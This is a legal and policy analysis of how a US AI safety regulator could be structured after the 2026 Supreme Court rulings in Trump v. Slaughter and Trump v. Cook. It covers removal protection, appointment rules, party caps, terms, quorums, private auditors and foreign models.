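In January 2025 the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. After Trump replaced Lina Khan as chair, she resigned, and in March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct but told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by the 1935 precedent. The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

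Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that the president can answer for his subordinates only if he can dismiss them. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed, which he can't do alone. Roberts also cited the First Congress, which debated in 1789 whether the Senate should have to approve dismissals and concluded that the power to dismiss was the president's.

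Roberts then applied the 1935 reasoning to today's FTC. The agency writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies, judges them in its own proceedings, and sues for penalties that have run into billions of dollars. He classed all of this as executive work. The majority read *Humphrey's Executor* as still covering, at most, bodies that exercise no executive power, and overruled whatever else was left of it.

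Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal. Congress and the presidents had worked out the balance between them for 140 years, and she thought judges should have left it alone. Her practical objection matters most for appointment rules. A president can evade a party cap by dismissing every commissioner from the other party. He can cut a fixed term short whenever he likes, and he could dismiss enough commissioners to leave only the chair, at a time when the FTC was already down to two members.

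Sotomayor expects the ruling to apply to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and is probably the closest existing model for a body that licenses AI. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thought the majority's language was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The majority did not rule on judges in specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, on lower-ranking officials or on the Federal Reserve.

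An AI safety regulator with the powers in the current bills would not fit any of these gaps, because its rules, orders and fines would be much like the FTC's. The independent agency in Senator-elect El-Sayed's framework could have commissioners, fixed terms and its own budget, but if it had binding powers, the president could almost certainly dismiss its heads.

It would be risky for Congress to write for-cause protection into an AI law anyway and let the courts decide. In earlier cases of this kind the Court struck out the protection and left the rest of the agency standing, though the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that *Slaughter* did not settle the point for the FTC. The likely result would be a regulator that keeps all its powers but whose leaders the president can dismiss at will. Congress could add a clause that cancels the powers if the protection is struck down, but then a developer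 could strip its regulator of those powers by winning one lawsuit.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, raised a related problem in a separate opinion. Congress can grant a power by simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto any attempt to take it back. A sensible test for each power in an AI bill is therefore whether lawmakers would trust a president they opposed with it.

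### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court treated the central bank differently. In August 2025 a federal housing official had accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. Trump called on social media for her to resign and within a week declared her dismissed. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

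The government had not disputed that Congress may protect Federal Reserve governors from dismissal, but Justice Clarence Thomas did. Roberts replied that the founders knew even a suspicion of political meddling with money could ruin a nation's credit, so they kept the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, outside the president's control. Their successors did much the same with the Second Bank, where the president appointed only five of the 25 directors. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as the modern heir to both banks.

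An AI regulator could argue that trust in a safety verdict is just as fragile. If people thought a company had won approval through friendship with the president, they could infer little about the model from it. Sotomayor gives this argument some support, since she saw no reason to limit the reasoning to monetary policy. But the exception depends on a line of institutions going back to the founding, and no early American institution licensed dangerous technology.

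The votes on the Supreme Court are also against protecting an AI regulator's leaders from dismissal at will. Three of the five justices who sided with Cook had dissented in *Slaughter*. The other two, Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, had voted that same day to let the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will. An AI regulator would need both of their votes, or a vote from one of the other four justices. Moving AI oversight into the Federal Reserve would probably fail too, because Roberts declined in a footnote to suggest that Congress could give the bank new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

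The exception is new. *Cook* came to the Court as a request for interim relief, and Paul, Weiss reports that Justices Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett objected to the Court saying so much at that stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) nonetheless treats the ruling as holding that the protection is constitutional.

*Cook* is more useful to people drafting rules for an AI regulator as a guide to what "cause" should mean. The Court required an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. The alleged fault must also show that the person is unfit for the post, and wanting a more congenial replacement is not enough. States and private bodies can still protect their leaders from dismissal without cause, and they could copy these terms into a statute or by-laws.

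### Why Congress cannot fill the seats itself

Congress might try to offset the president's power by choosing some commissioners itself, but the Supreme Court ruled such an arrangement unconstitutional in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The case concerned the Federal Election Commission. Under a 1974 law, congressional leaders chose four of its six voting members, the president chose two, and both chambers had to confirm all six.

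The Court's reasoning starts from the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer of the United States. The president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them, as with SEC and FTC commissioners. Congress may instead let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under the direction of someone the Senate has confirmed. Congressional leaders, state attorneys general and scientific academies are not on that list, so they could not appoint members of a federal AI regulator with binding powers. Jayapal's council of state attorneys general avoids the problem because it would only advise.

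Under *Buckley*, the Election Commission's gathering and publishing of information was not executive in this sense, and the *Slaughter* majority confirmed that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Congress could therefore try creating a body that tested AI models and reported the results to lawmakers, with leaders protected from at-will dismissal and no power to block a release. This body could serve as the second team, so that a developer would gain less from an official's silence.

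The limits of this option are uncertain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies that *Slaughter* may change. A testing body would also need access to unreleased models, and the power to force a company to hand them over resembles executive power.

An 1886 precedent also lets Congress protect inferior officers appointed by a department head from dismissal without cause, so the Commerce Secretary could appoint a chief model tester with that protection. The *Slaughter* majority did not overturn that precedent, but Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to agency heads. Protection matters for testers because their jobs have become less secure. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that removes ordinary civil-service protection from tens of thousands more federal posts.

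### Comparing the forms that remain

| Legal form | Who chooses the leaders | Who can dismiss them | Guards best against | Most exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal commission with binding powers | President, with Senate consent | President, at will | A company privately winning over one official | A president who wants loyalists |
| Federal testing body that only reports | President, or perhaps Congress | Depends on the statute | Suppression of test results | Companies refusing access |
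| SRO | Member firms and the board | The board, or the supervising agency for misconduct | Sudden dismissals by the White House | The firms that elect and fund it |
| Licensed auditors | Each auditor's owners | The owners, while the agency can end the licence | Control of all testing by one office | Developers shopping for a lenient auditor |
| State board with several appointing officials | Governor, attorney general and legislative leaders | Whoever appointed the member | Control by one state official | Federal law overriding state rules |
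| EU AI Office | European Commission | European Commission | Control by one national leader | Trade pressure and bargaining between governments |
| UK regulator with its own statute | A minister | The minister, for stated causes | Open dismissal over a single decision | Pressure to resign |

A federal commission still has advantages over an office with a single head. A company has to persuade several people, and a commissioner who loses a vote can publish her reasons. The Senate can reject a bad replacement, though it can't reinstate the person the president dismissed. Congress could also require the regulator to publish its test results by a fixed date, so that the president couldn't hide them by dismissing its leaders. *Slaughter* does not prevent such a rule, because the rule limits secrecy without restricting the president's choice of staff.

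Private bodies avoid *Slaughter* only if courts accept that they are private. The accounting board in the 2010 case was formally a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appointed its members and the Court treated them as officers of the United States. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it for public ends and the government permanently controlled most of its board. Courts would also treat an AI SRO as part of the government if the president appointed most of its board. A board elected by industry would stay outside the doctrine, but developers could capture it much more easily. How many seats industry should hold is a separate decision, but it also affects whether courts treat the body as private.

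The Constitution also restricts what a private body may do, under the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and doping rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and a different appeals court upheld the amended law.

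Punishment raises the same problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If that reasoning applied to AI, an SRO could not permanently shut out a developer without agency review. It would need an agency that could review its emergency orders within hours, because a delay of weeks could defeat their purpose. The supervising agency would also have to be able to rewrite the SRO's standards, which would again give the president's appointees influence over them.

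Licensed auditors have less power, since they only check whether a company meets a standard, and the government decides what to do if it doesn't. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices; Connecticut set up a pilot programme for approved verification organisations (Wilf-Townsend, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, 2026).

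### California's divided appointments

The Appointments Clause does not bind the states, so a state can divide appointments in ways that *Buckley* forbids at the federal level. California did this with its privacy agency, which voters created in 2020. The governor appoints the chair and one other member of its five-person board. The attorney general, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each. Whoever appointed a member can dismiss them without cause, and no member can serve more than eight consecutive years.

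No official can appoint or dismiss a majority of the board, so a governor who wanted control would need the help of at least one other appointing authority. But the system divides power between offices, not parties, and Democrats have held all four offices since the agency began. The board can also give in to pressure without anyone being dismissed. In 2025, while it was drafting rules on automated decisions, Governor Gavin Newsom and a group of legislators warned that the draft went too far, and in May the board voted to narrow it. Industry had lobbied for the same change. The board may have found the objections persuasive, so the vote doesn't prove capture, but it does show that dividing appointments doesn't remove informal pressure.

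California also has a law on private verification, SB 813, which was enacted in September 2026. It began in 2025 as a bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney under which the attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI developers. That version had no appointed commission. The attorney general, an elected official, would have chosen the certifiers, and each certifier would have chosen its own board. Legislators later amended the bill, so anyone who wants to copy the law should check whether the final text leaves approval to the attorney general or gives it to a new body, and who appoints that body's members.

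Congress can also override any state regulator's rules, and several federal proposals in 2026 would have limited state AI laws. And a state can't easily get classified evidence about the weapons and cyberattack risks that matter most in frontier models.

### Europe outside the American doctrine

The EU has taken almost the opposite view of dismissals. Its law requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence. In 2012, Hungary reorganised its authority and ended the commissioner's term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, but only in 2014, more than two years after he had lost the job.

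For the most capable AI models, though, the EU's AI Act gives enforcement to the European Commission rather than an independent authority. The Commission works through an AI Office staffed by its own officials. Its members must refuse instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. No prime minister can therefore dismiss the head of the AI Office. But the Commission also negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry, and this work can conflict with enforcing the rules against a large American developer.

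Britain has no AI safety regulator. Its AI Security Institute tests models from inside a government department and can't order companies to do anything. The Competition and Markets Authority gives a better idea of how a British AI regulator might fare. A minister can remove its chair only for reasons such as misbehaviour or failure to do the job. But in January 2025 the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, resigned after ministers decided they wanted someone more committed to their plans for economic growth. Because he wasn't formally dismissed, the legal protection didn't help him. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's UK business.

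### Private overseers or a president whom voters can blame

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that *Slaughter* makes private oversight of AI more attractive. Supporters of outside auditors used to stress that auditors could pay for scarce experts and adapt faster than an agency. Wilf-Townsend adds that they offer protection from politics, citing the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the move. In June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, and by Anthropic's account the order did not explain the security concern in detail.

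An independent auditor could have supplied evidence about those models that did not come from the government or the company. Wilf-Townsend also points out that nobody can abruptly dismiss an auditor's leaders by letter, and that Congress could require a formal process before an agency ended an auditor's contract. He thinks complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, and he would leave national security reviews with the executive branch.

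The case for presidential control is serious. Roberts argues that protecting commissioners from dismissal by the president does not free them from politics, because Congress gains influence over them when the president loses it. If the president can dismiss everyone who makes a decision, voters know whom to punish for a bad one. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Pacific Legal Foundation, 2026), Caruso describes protected commissioners as having no meaningful check on their power.

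Humphrey's own career supports the case for at-will removal. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey seems to have owed his seat mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps also to close ties to northwestern timber firms that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. For-cause protection would have kept a commissioner like that in place just as firmly as an honest one. If an AI developer got a friend appointed, at-will removal would let the next president dismiss that person immediately.

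Sotomayor answers that presidents could already steer protected agencies by picking the chair, influencing the budget and dismissing anyone who neglected the job. Accountability to voters also works badly when they can't see the evidence. Few people could judge whether the June order against Anthropic was reasonable, so most voters had no good basis for rewarding or punishing the president for it. Gorsuch adds that a president who controls every agency can threaten a company in several ways at once. He mentions the FCC chairman, who hinted in 2025 at further action against broadcasters after objecting to a late-night host's remarks.

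Wilf-Townsend has the better argument about testing, though not about enforcement. Private auditors can make it harder to hide or invent a safety problem, but they can't stop a president from ignoring their findings or using export controls again. The agency that licenses them would also answer to the president.

Much then depends on who picks and pays the auditors. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors systematically under-reported pollution when factories chose and paid them. When researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An agency could choose the auditors instead, but the president could then pressure the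 agency. Drawing auditors by lot from a licensed pool would take the choice away from both the companies and the agency.

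## Set the number of seats, the party limits and the terms

A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can empty a commission in a day, but he still needs the Senate's consent to refill it. Rules on seats, party limits and terms therefore still have some effect after *Slaughter*, although Congress wrote most of the existing ones believing that commissioners, once confirmed, could stay in office.

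### The rules at seven agencies

Congress could copy the rules of several existing bodies, including the FTC, the FCC, the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, which oversees derivatives markets), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Federal Election Commission (FEC, which enforces campaign finance law) and the Federal Reserve Board.

| Agency | Seats | Party cap | Term | Service after the term ends |
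|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 5 | 3 | 7 years | Until a successor takes office |
| FCC | 5 | 3 | 5 years | Until a successor takes office or the next session of Congress ends |
| SEC | 5 | 3 | 5 years | Same as the FCC |
| CFTC | 5 | 3 | 5 years | Same as the FCC |
| NRC | 5 | 3 | 5 years | None |
| FEC | 6 | 3 | 6 years, one term only | Until a successor takes office |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | None | 14 years | Until a successor takes office |

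Congress has written party caps into law since at least 1882, when it created a five-member commission to enforce a ban on voting by polygamists in Utah. More than half of all federal multimember agencies now have a party cap, according to Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*. Krotoszynski, Hodge and Wintermyer (2015), in *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism*, counted about 950 bills since 1989 that proposed a new federal body with a required party split.

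A party cap limits how many seats one party can hold but doesn't reserve any for the other, so a president facing a cap of three on a five-member commission can fill three seats from his own party and nominate nobody for the other two. Feinstein and Hemel warned in 2018 that a president could tilt an agency this way. Three agencies have recently had empty seats while complying with their caps. At the end of 2025, the CFTC had one commissioner for its five seats. The SEC's last Democrat left in January 2026, leaving three Republicans. When the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* that June, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans.

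### How quickly a president can take control

At the SEC, where one of five terms ends each June, a president fills four seats in four years and, allowing for confirmations, has chosen a majority by late in his third. The Federal Reserve Board's seven terms last fourteen years, and one ends every two years. A president fills two seats in four years and reaches four, a bare majority, only in his eighth year. For any evenly staggered board the rule is

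seats that open = seats on the board × years in office ÷ length of a term

Early resignations shorten the real term and so speed everything up, as this table of invented but realistic departures shows.

| Board | Openings in four years | Openings in eight years | Openings in four years with early departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seats, 5-year terms | 4 | 8 | 5, if each member leaves a year early |
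| 5 seats, 7-year terms | About 3 | About 6 | 4, if each member leaves two years early |
| 7 seats, 14-year terms | 2 | 4 | 4, if each member leaves halfway through |

If commissioners vote with their party, a president needs only three members from his party to have control, whether or not he chose them himself. A party cap helps him get there. Suppose he follows a president of the other party and inherits three opponents and two allies. He gains control as soon as one opponent's term ends, which could be as early as his first June, or as late as his third if both allies' terms end first. If the order were random, this would happen on average about ten and a half months after his inauguration. Without a cap, he could inherit five opponents and have to wait for three terms to end. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that effective caps threaten a sitting president less than their critics suppose.

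Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, measured how long presidents took to gain majorities on twelve commissions, using 90 cases from the first terms of presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush. Control came slowly, contrary to their expectation that rapid turnover would bring it quickly. Leaving out the FEC and presidents who had filled a newly created commission, presidents needed nine or ten months on average to gain a party majority and 26 months to appoint a majority themselves. The wait for a party majority averaged 13 to 14 months after a change of party in the White House, against one or two when a president followed someone from his own party. For Bill Clinton and George W. Bush it averaged 20 months.

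Part of the explanation is that outgoing presidents usually give the longest-lasting terms to their own partisans. A new president from the other party found more empty seats, 0.76 per commission against 0.39, but his own party had held most of them, so filling them only kept its numbers the same. Opposition commissioners also stayed longer after a change of party, leaving about four and a half months before their terms ended, while commissioners from the new president's party left about eleven months early. Between 1930 and 1980 the average commissioner left nine to seventeen months early. By George W. Bush's presidency the figure had fallen to two months, and a quarter of those who left in his first term had stayed past the end of their terms.

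A president who can remove members at will can avoid those delays. Suppose he dismisses three opponents from a five-member commission, leaving two allies. Whether the allies can act depends on the quorum, the number of members who must take part before a commission can act. If the quorum is a majority of the members in office, as at the FTC, the two allies can issue orders immediately. If the law fixes the quorum at three, they can do nothing until the Senate confirms another member. A fixed quorum in the statute can therefore partly replace the protection that staggered terms used to give, because the president must bargain with the Senate before he can use the commission.

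Lawsuits do little to undo a dismissal. Rebecca Slaughter waited 15 months after her dismissal for the Supreme Court to decide her case, and her fellow commissioner Alvaro Bedoya dropped out of the case before the ruling to look for other work, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* (2026).

### Whether party caps bring in real opponents

Observers long suspected that presidents met the party limits by appointing members of the other party who agreed with them. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee found that presidents of both parties had avoided choosing genuine members of the opposing party. One of the worst examples was James Quello, a Democrat whom Richard Nixon appointed to the FCC and who had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign in 1972.

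Feinstein and Hemel tested the suspicion on 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They looked up 722 appointees in a database of political donations, which scores people from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative) according to the candidates they have supported. One unit is the standard deviation among all donors. They found scores for 578 appointees, of whom 362 belonged to the president's party. The table gives the average distance between the scores of appointees from the president's party and those from outside it.

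| President | Own-party appointees | Cross-party appointees | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (from 1979) | 11 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 56 | 38 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 39 | 17 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | 75 | 48 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 112 | 65 | 1.70 |
| Obama (to 2014) | 69 | 39 | 1.92 |

The gap more than doubled. From 2000 onwards, appointees from the same party had almost the same views whether a Democratic or a Republican president appointed them. The method is limited because a fifth of the appointees left no usable record of donations and the Carter figure comes from only 20 people. People who want a government job might also give money to look loyal, but a third of the FCC appointees had given to both parties, which would do little to show loyalty to either.

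The pattern lasted into Trump's first term. *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*, by the same two authors, discusses the two people he nominated together for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Kevin McIntyre was a partner at a law firm that Trump favoured. Richard Glick was a registered Democrat, a regular donor to Democrats and the Democrats' top lawyer on the Senate energy committee.

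Researchers disagree about why caps began to work. Devins and Lewis credit opposition senators, who delayed a president's nominees until he agreed to name someone they trusted to the other party's seats. The Senate then often confirmed a Democrat and a Republican together. They cite a 2007 working paper by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, which found that the share of nominees confirmed within two days of each other rose from 24% before 1980 to 48% afterwards. Feinstein and Hemel give more weight to the disappearance of conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans, which left presidents unable to find qualified people from the other party who shared their views. If pressure from senators were the main cause, the gap should be widest when the president's opponents control the Senate, but they found no such relationship.

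Both explanations are weaker for an AI safety regulator. In November 2013 the Senate stopped requiring 60 votes to end debate on agency nominees, which took away a minority's strongest tool. A majority can still insist on a package, as Senate Democrats could from January 2027. But after *Slaughter* a president can accept the package, wait until the Senate has confirmed his own nominee and then dismiss the Democrat. The senators could then punish him only by rejecting his next nominee.

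When few members of the other party share a president's views, a party cap limits his control, but only on questions that divide the parties. AI safety doesn't divide them neatly. Republicans such as Celeste Maloy and Mike Lawler have joined Democrats on bills for mandatory safety rules, while the industry's light-regulation network campaigned in both parties' races. A president who wanted quick releases could probably find a Democrat who held conventional liberal views on taxes and unions but shared his relaxed view of AI. Her donations would place her far from him politically, but they would agree on the regulator's work. A cap therefore protects better against control by a party than against control by developers.

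### Whether opposition members change decisions

Ho analysed roughly 100,000 votes by 46 FCC commissioners between 1965 and 2006. By Devins and Lewis's account, commissioners' party strongly predicted their votes, even among commissioners appointed by presidents of the same party. So a Democrat appointed by a Republican president generally voted like a Democrat. Ho also found that after 1980 Republican presidents appeared to appoint Democrats who were more liberal than the ones Democratic presidents chose.

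Differences in how commissioners vote may not change a commission's decisions, because three commissioners can outvote two every time. Which party holds the majority seems to matter a great deal. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled against employers in about 80% of cases under members appointed by Nixon, Ford and Carter, and in about half under members appointed by Reagan. Devins and Lewis argue that once the president's party has a majority, commissions now follow the president more closely than they did before 1980, though they call this part of their work impressionistic.

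Their count of Supreme Court briefs adds little support. Four agencies filed jointly with the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Court, in 63 of 68 cases in the 1970s and 148 of 157 between 1995 and 2004, almost the same share. Without the NLRB, which always filed jointly, the share rose from 14 of 19 to 81 of 90, but the early number is too small to prove much.

Two outvoted commissioners might still influence the other three. Feinstein and Hemel discuss the idea that minority members alert Congress and the courts to questionable decisions, so that neither has to watch every decision. Commissioners may also moderate their views when they have to argue with opponents. Studies of federal appeals courts have found that judges vote in a less partisan way when their panel includes a judge from the other side, but it is unknown whether the same happens on commissions. Feinstein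 and Hemel add that a commissioner may feel grateful to the president who appointed her, since Supreme Court justices side with the government more often while the president who chose them is still in office.

For an AI safety regulator, outvoted commissioners' ability to raise the alarm is probably the more useful of these effects. A commissioner who has read the test results can still object publicly after losing a vote on a dangerous model, so a developer that has won over three commissioners can't rely on the other two keeping quiet. This works only if she can see the results, so Congress could give every commissioner her own staff and a right to all test data. It could also require the commission to publish dissents quickly, removing only security-sensitive details.

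### How a cap treats independents

None of the laws that Feinstein and Hemel studied requires a president to choose someone from the other party. If a law caps each party at three of five seats, a Republican president could name three Republicans and two independents, or two libertarians. Presidents have rarely done so. Of the 216 cross-party appointments, only seven went to independents, and most of those seven had ties to the other party. In three cases, a Democratic president chose someone who had worked for a Republican senator. Mary Schapiro, whom Reagan put on the SEC as an independent, later chaired the CFTC under Clinton and the SEC under Obama.

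The US Commission on Civil Rights, which investigates and reports but cannot regulate, shows how the gap could be used. By law, no more than four of its eight members may be from the same party. In 2003 and 2004 two Republican members changed their registration to independent, and George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans, so six members were Republicans or recent Republicans. The Justice Department approved because its lawyers advised that only the members' party affiliation at the time of the new appointment counted.

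An AI safety regulator would be easier to stack this way than most agencies, because many technical experts have never joined a party and an unaffiliated nominee would not look suspicious. Some states, including Texas, do not register voters by party. Congress could partly prevent such stacking by counting as a Republican or Democrat anyone who, in the previous five years, had registered with that party, worked for its officials or mainly given money to its candidates. Donation records make this test practical, though some nominees would have none and others would have given to both sides. The law should apply the definition throughout a commissioner's term, so that commissioners could not free up one of their party's seats by re-registering.

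A truly independent expert could still fill one of the seats outside the president's party. That may be good for a technical regulator, but she would have no senators to support her and no party to publicise her dissents.

### Odd and even numbers of seats

A five-member commission normally avoids tied votes. Congress gave the FEC six seats, with at most three from one party, and requires four votes for its most important decisions. Neither party can therefore use campaign finance law against the other without at least one vote from outside its own ranks. But if the commission deadlocks three to three on whether a candidate broke the law, the case usually ends there, however strong the evidence.

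One party could not use a six-seat AI safety regulator against a company it disliked, which is attractive if one fears a president who rewards friends. But a developer could escape a penalty with the support of only three commissioners, who could all come from one party. A tie would keep a new model off the market under MONITOR's approach, in which a developer needs approval first, but would allow its release if the regulator had only a fixed period in which to object.

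Congress can decide in advance what happens when a vote is tied. The US International Trade Commission also has six members, and when they split evenly on whether unfairly priced or subsidised imports have injured an American industry, the law treats the tie as a finding of injury. A similar rule for AI could hold back a model for a limited time if commissioners split evenly on whether it posed a catastrophic risk, while treating a tie on a fine as an acquittal.

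A commission with an odd number of seats can also deadlock when a member leaves. The FCC was tied two to two from January 2021 until September 2023. President Joe Biden's nominee for the fifth seat, Gigi Sohn, withdrew in March 2023 after a long campaign against her by critics, including parts of the telecommunications and media industries. Blocking her appointment kept Democrats from gaining a majority, so her opponents did not need to win votes on individual rules.

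### What happens when seats are empty

The easiest way to prevent a vacancy is to let a commissioner stay until a successor arrives. FTC commissioners may do this without limit, while SEC commissioners may stay until the end of the next session of Congress, roughly a year and a half after the term ends. The NRC allows no extra time, so a delayed confirmation leaves the seat empty as soon as the term ends. But if the extra time is unlimited, an opposition Senate that likes a commissioner can keep her in place by never voting on her replacement, and a president content with an expired commissioner can deny her a secure term by never renominating her. A limit of about a year is a reasonable compromise, though at-will removal weakens it because the president can end an extended term whenever he wishes.

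The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets presidents fill many vacant posts with acting officials without a confirmation vote, normally for up to 210 days and longer while a nomination is pending. It doesn't cover members of the multimember boards that run independent agencies, so a president can't appoint an acting commissioner, though he can make a sitting commissioner the acting chair. This is a reason to prefer a commission to a single head inside the Commerce Department, where an acting official could run the AI regulator for months without the Senate having approved anyone for the job.

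The Constitution also lets a president fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. Reagan made six such appointments in his first year at three of the commissions in Devins and Lewis's study. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that a break of under ten days is normally too short for a recess appointment, and the Senate can avoid longer breaks by holding brief formal sessions.

A commission loses its quorum if enough seats stay empty. At the end of 2007, recess appointees held three of the FEC's six seats, members whose terms had expired held two, and one was vacant. Democratic senators were blocking a Republican nominee, Hans von Spakovsky, and Republicans refused to let the other nominees through without him. The recess appointments then expired, and the commission could not make major decisions for the first half of 2008. It lost its quorum again in the spring of 2025, after Trump dismissed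 a Democratic commissioner and two Republicans left. The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost the ability to issue new rules in 2007, when a nomination for one of its three seats failed.

Deciding cases without a quorum is worse than stopping work when the quorum is lost, because courts can overturn the decisions. The National Labor Relations Board had only two members for more than two years and decided nearly 600 cases in that time. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members had no power to decide them. Any developer fined by an AI commission without a quorum would cite that case to challenge the fine.

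A high quorum protects against a president who wants to use the regulator with a few loyalists, but it helps a president who wants the regulator to do nothing. The second danger may be greater for AI, because some developers would spend money to keep the regulator idle. Requiring a commission vote before any model above the threshold is released would counter this danger, because developers would lose money for each month the commission lacked a quorum, and their lobbyists would press for the empty seats to be filled. If models could instead be released unless the commission objected, developers would gain from every empty seat and have reason to lobby senators against nominees.

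The stricter default also has drawbacks. A president could empty the commission to block every company's releases at once, then offer relief through some other channel. A good model might be delayed for months while senators argued about something unrelated. Congress could reduce these problems by letting releases go ahead after a fixed delay if two licensed auditors, chosen by lot, found no serious danger. Before a vacancy occurs, the commission should also authorize a named official to issue emergency shutdown orders, so that stopping a dangerous model doesn't depend on a confirmation hearing.

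### Whether party caps survive *Slaughter*

*Slaughter* did not strike down any party cap, because the Court ruled on dismissal and a cap limits appointment. Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026) reports that the decision affects the members of dozens of agencies with similar protection from dismissal. Many of those agencies also have party caps, which are easier to evade without that protection.

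The legal argument against party caps predates *Slaughter*. In 1989 Justice Department lawyers argued that the Constitution gives Congress only one check on the president's choice of officers, the Senate's power to reject them. Krotoszynski and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that caps "quite literally force Presidents to rely on political enemies" to do executive work. The ruling strengthens this objection, because the majority's reasoning depends on the president controlling everyone who exercises his power.

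One argument for party caps is that Congress has used them for more than 140 years and presidents have observed them. Feinstein and Hemel found no case in which a president had exceeded one. Congress also sets other qualifications for office, such as the transport safety credentials it requires of some members of the National Transportation Safety Board. Opponents of caps would answer that expertise, unlike party membership, helps a person do the job. *Slaughter* also makes caps less of a burden on presidents, who can now dismiss a political opponent they had to appoint.

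Courts may never settle whether party caps are constitutional. In 1993 the National Rifle Association's political committee challenged the FEC's cap, and an appeals court declined to rule because nobody could show that the president would otherwise have chosen more members from his own party. Another appeals court also declined to rule in 1999. Feinstein and Hemel know of no lawsuit that tried to enforce a cap by asking a court to cancel an agency's decision. If a president nominated a fourth member of his party to an AI commission and the Senate confirmed the nominee, it is unclear who could undo the appointment.

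In practice, the Senate enforces a party cap by refusing to confirm nominees, when it wants to. Devins (2026) argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* that political bargaining has mattered more than agency design or Supreme Court doctrine, and that Congress has largely accepted presidential control. His argument fits the FTC's recent history better than his 2008 article with Lewis, which found that limits on appointment and removal were working as well as they could. A cap is still worth including in an AI law because it has no downside and gives a willing Senate a clear reason to reject a nominee. Congress should state that the rest of the law stands if a court strikes the cap down.

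### ControlAI's proposed commission

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is one of the few designs for an AI commission that include appointment rules. It would turn the former US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into an independent agency that licensed frontier developers and might be funded by fees from them. The president would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and name the chair. No party could have more than "half-plus-one of the members". ControlAI presents this as similar to the SEC, but the paper does not specify the number of seats, the length of terms, the quorum or how independents would be treated.

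A cap of half the members plus one has different effects on boards of different sizes. With five seats it comes to three and a half, so a party could hold three, as at the SEC. With six it comes to four, which would allow a party majority where the FEC's law allows only a tie. If "members" means the commissioners in office rather than the seats, a commission reduced to three could have only two from one party, so a president could not appoint three loyalists and leave the other seats empty. That reading would improve on existing caps. However, if courts followed the Justice Department's 2004 advice on party-switching, they would apply the limit only when someone new joined. A president could still appoint a balanced commission of five and then dismiss both opponents.

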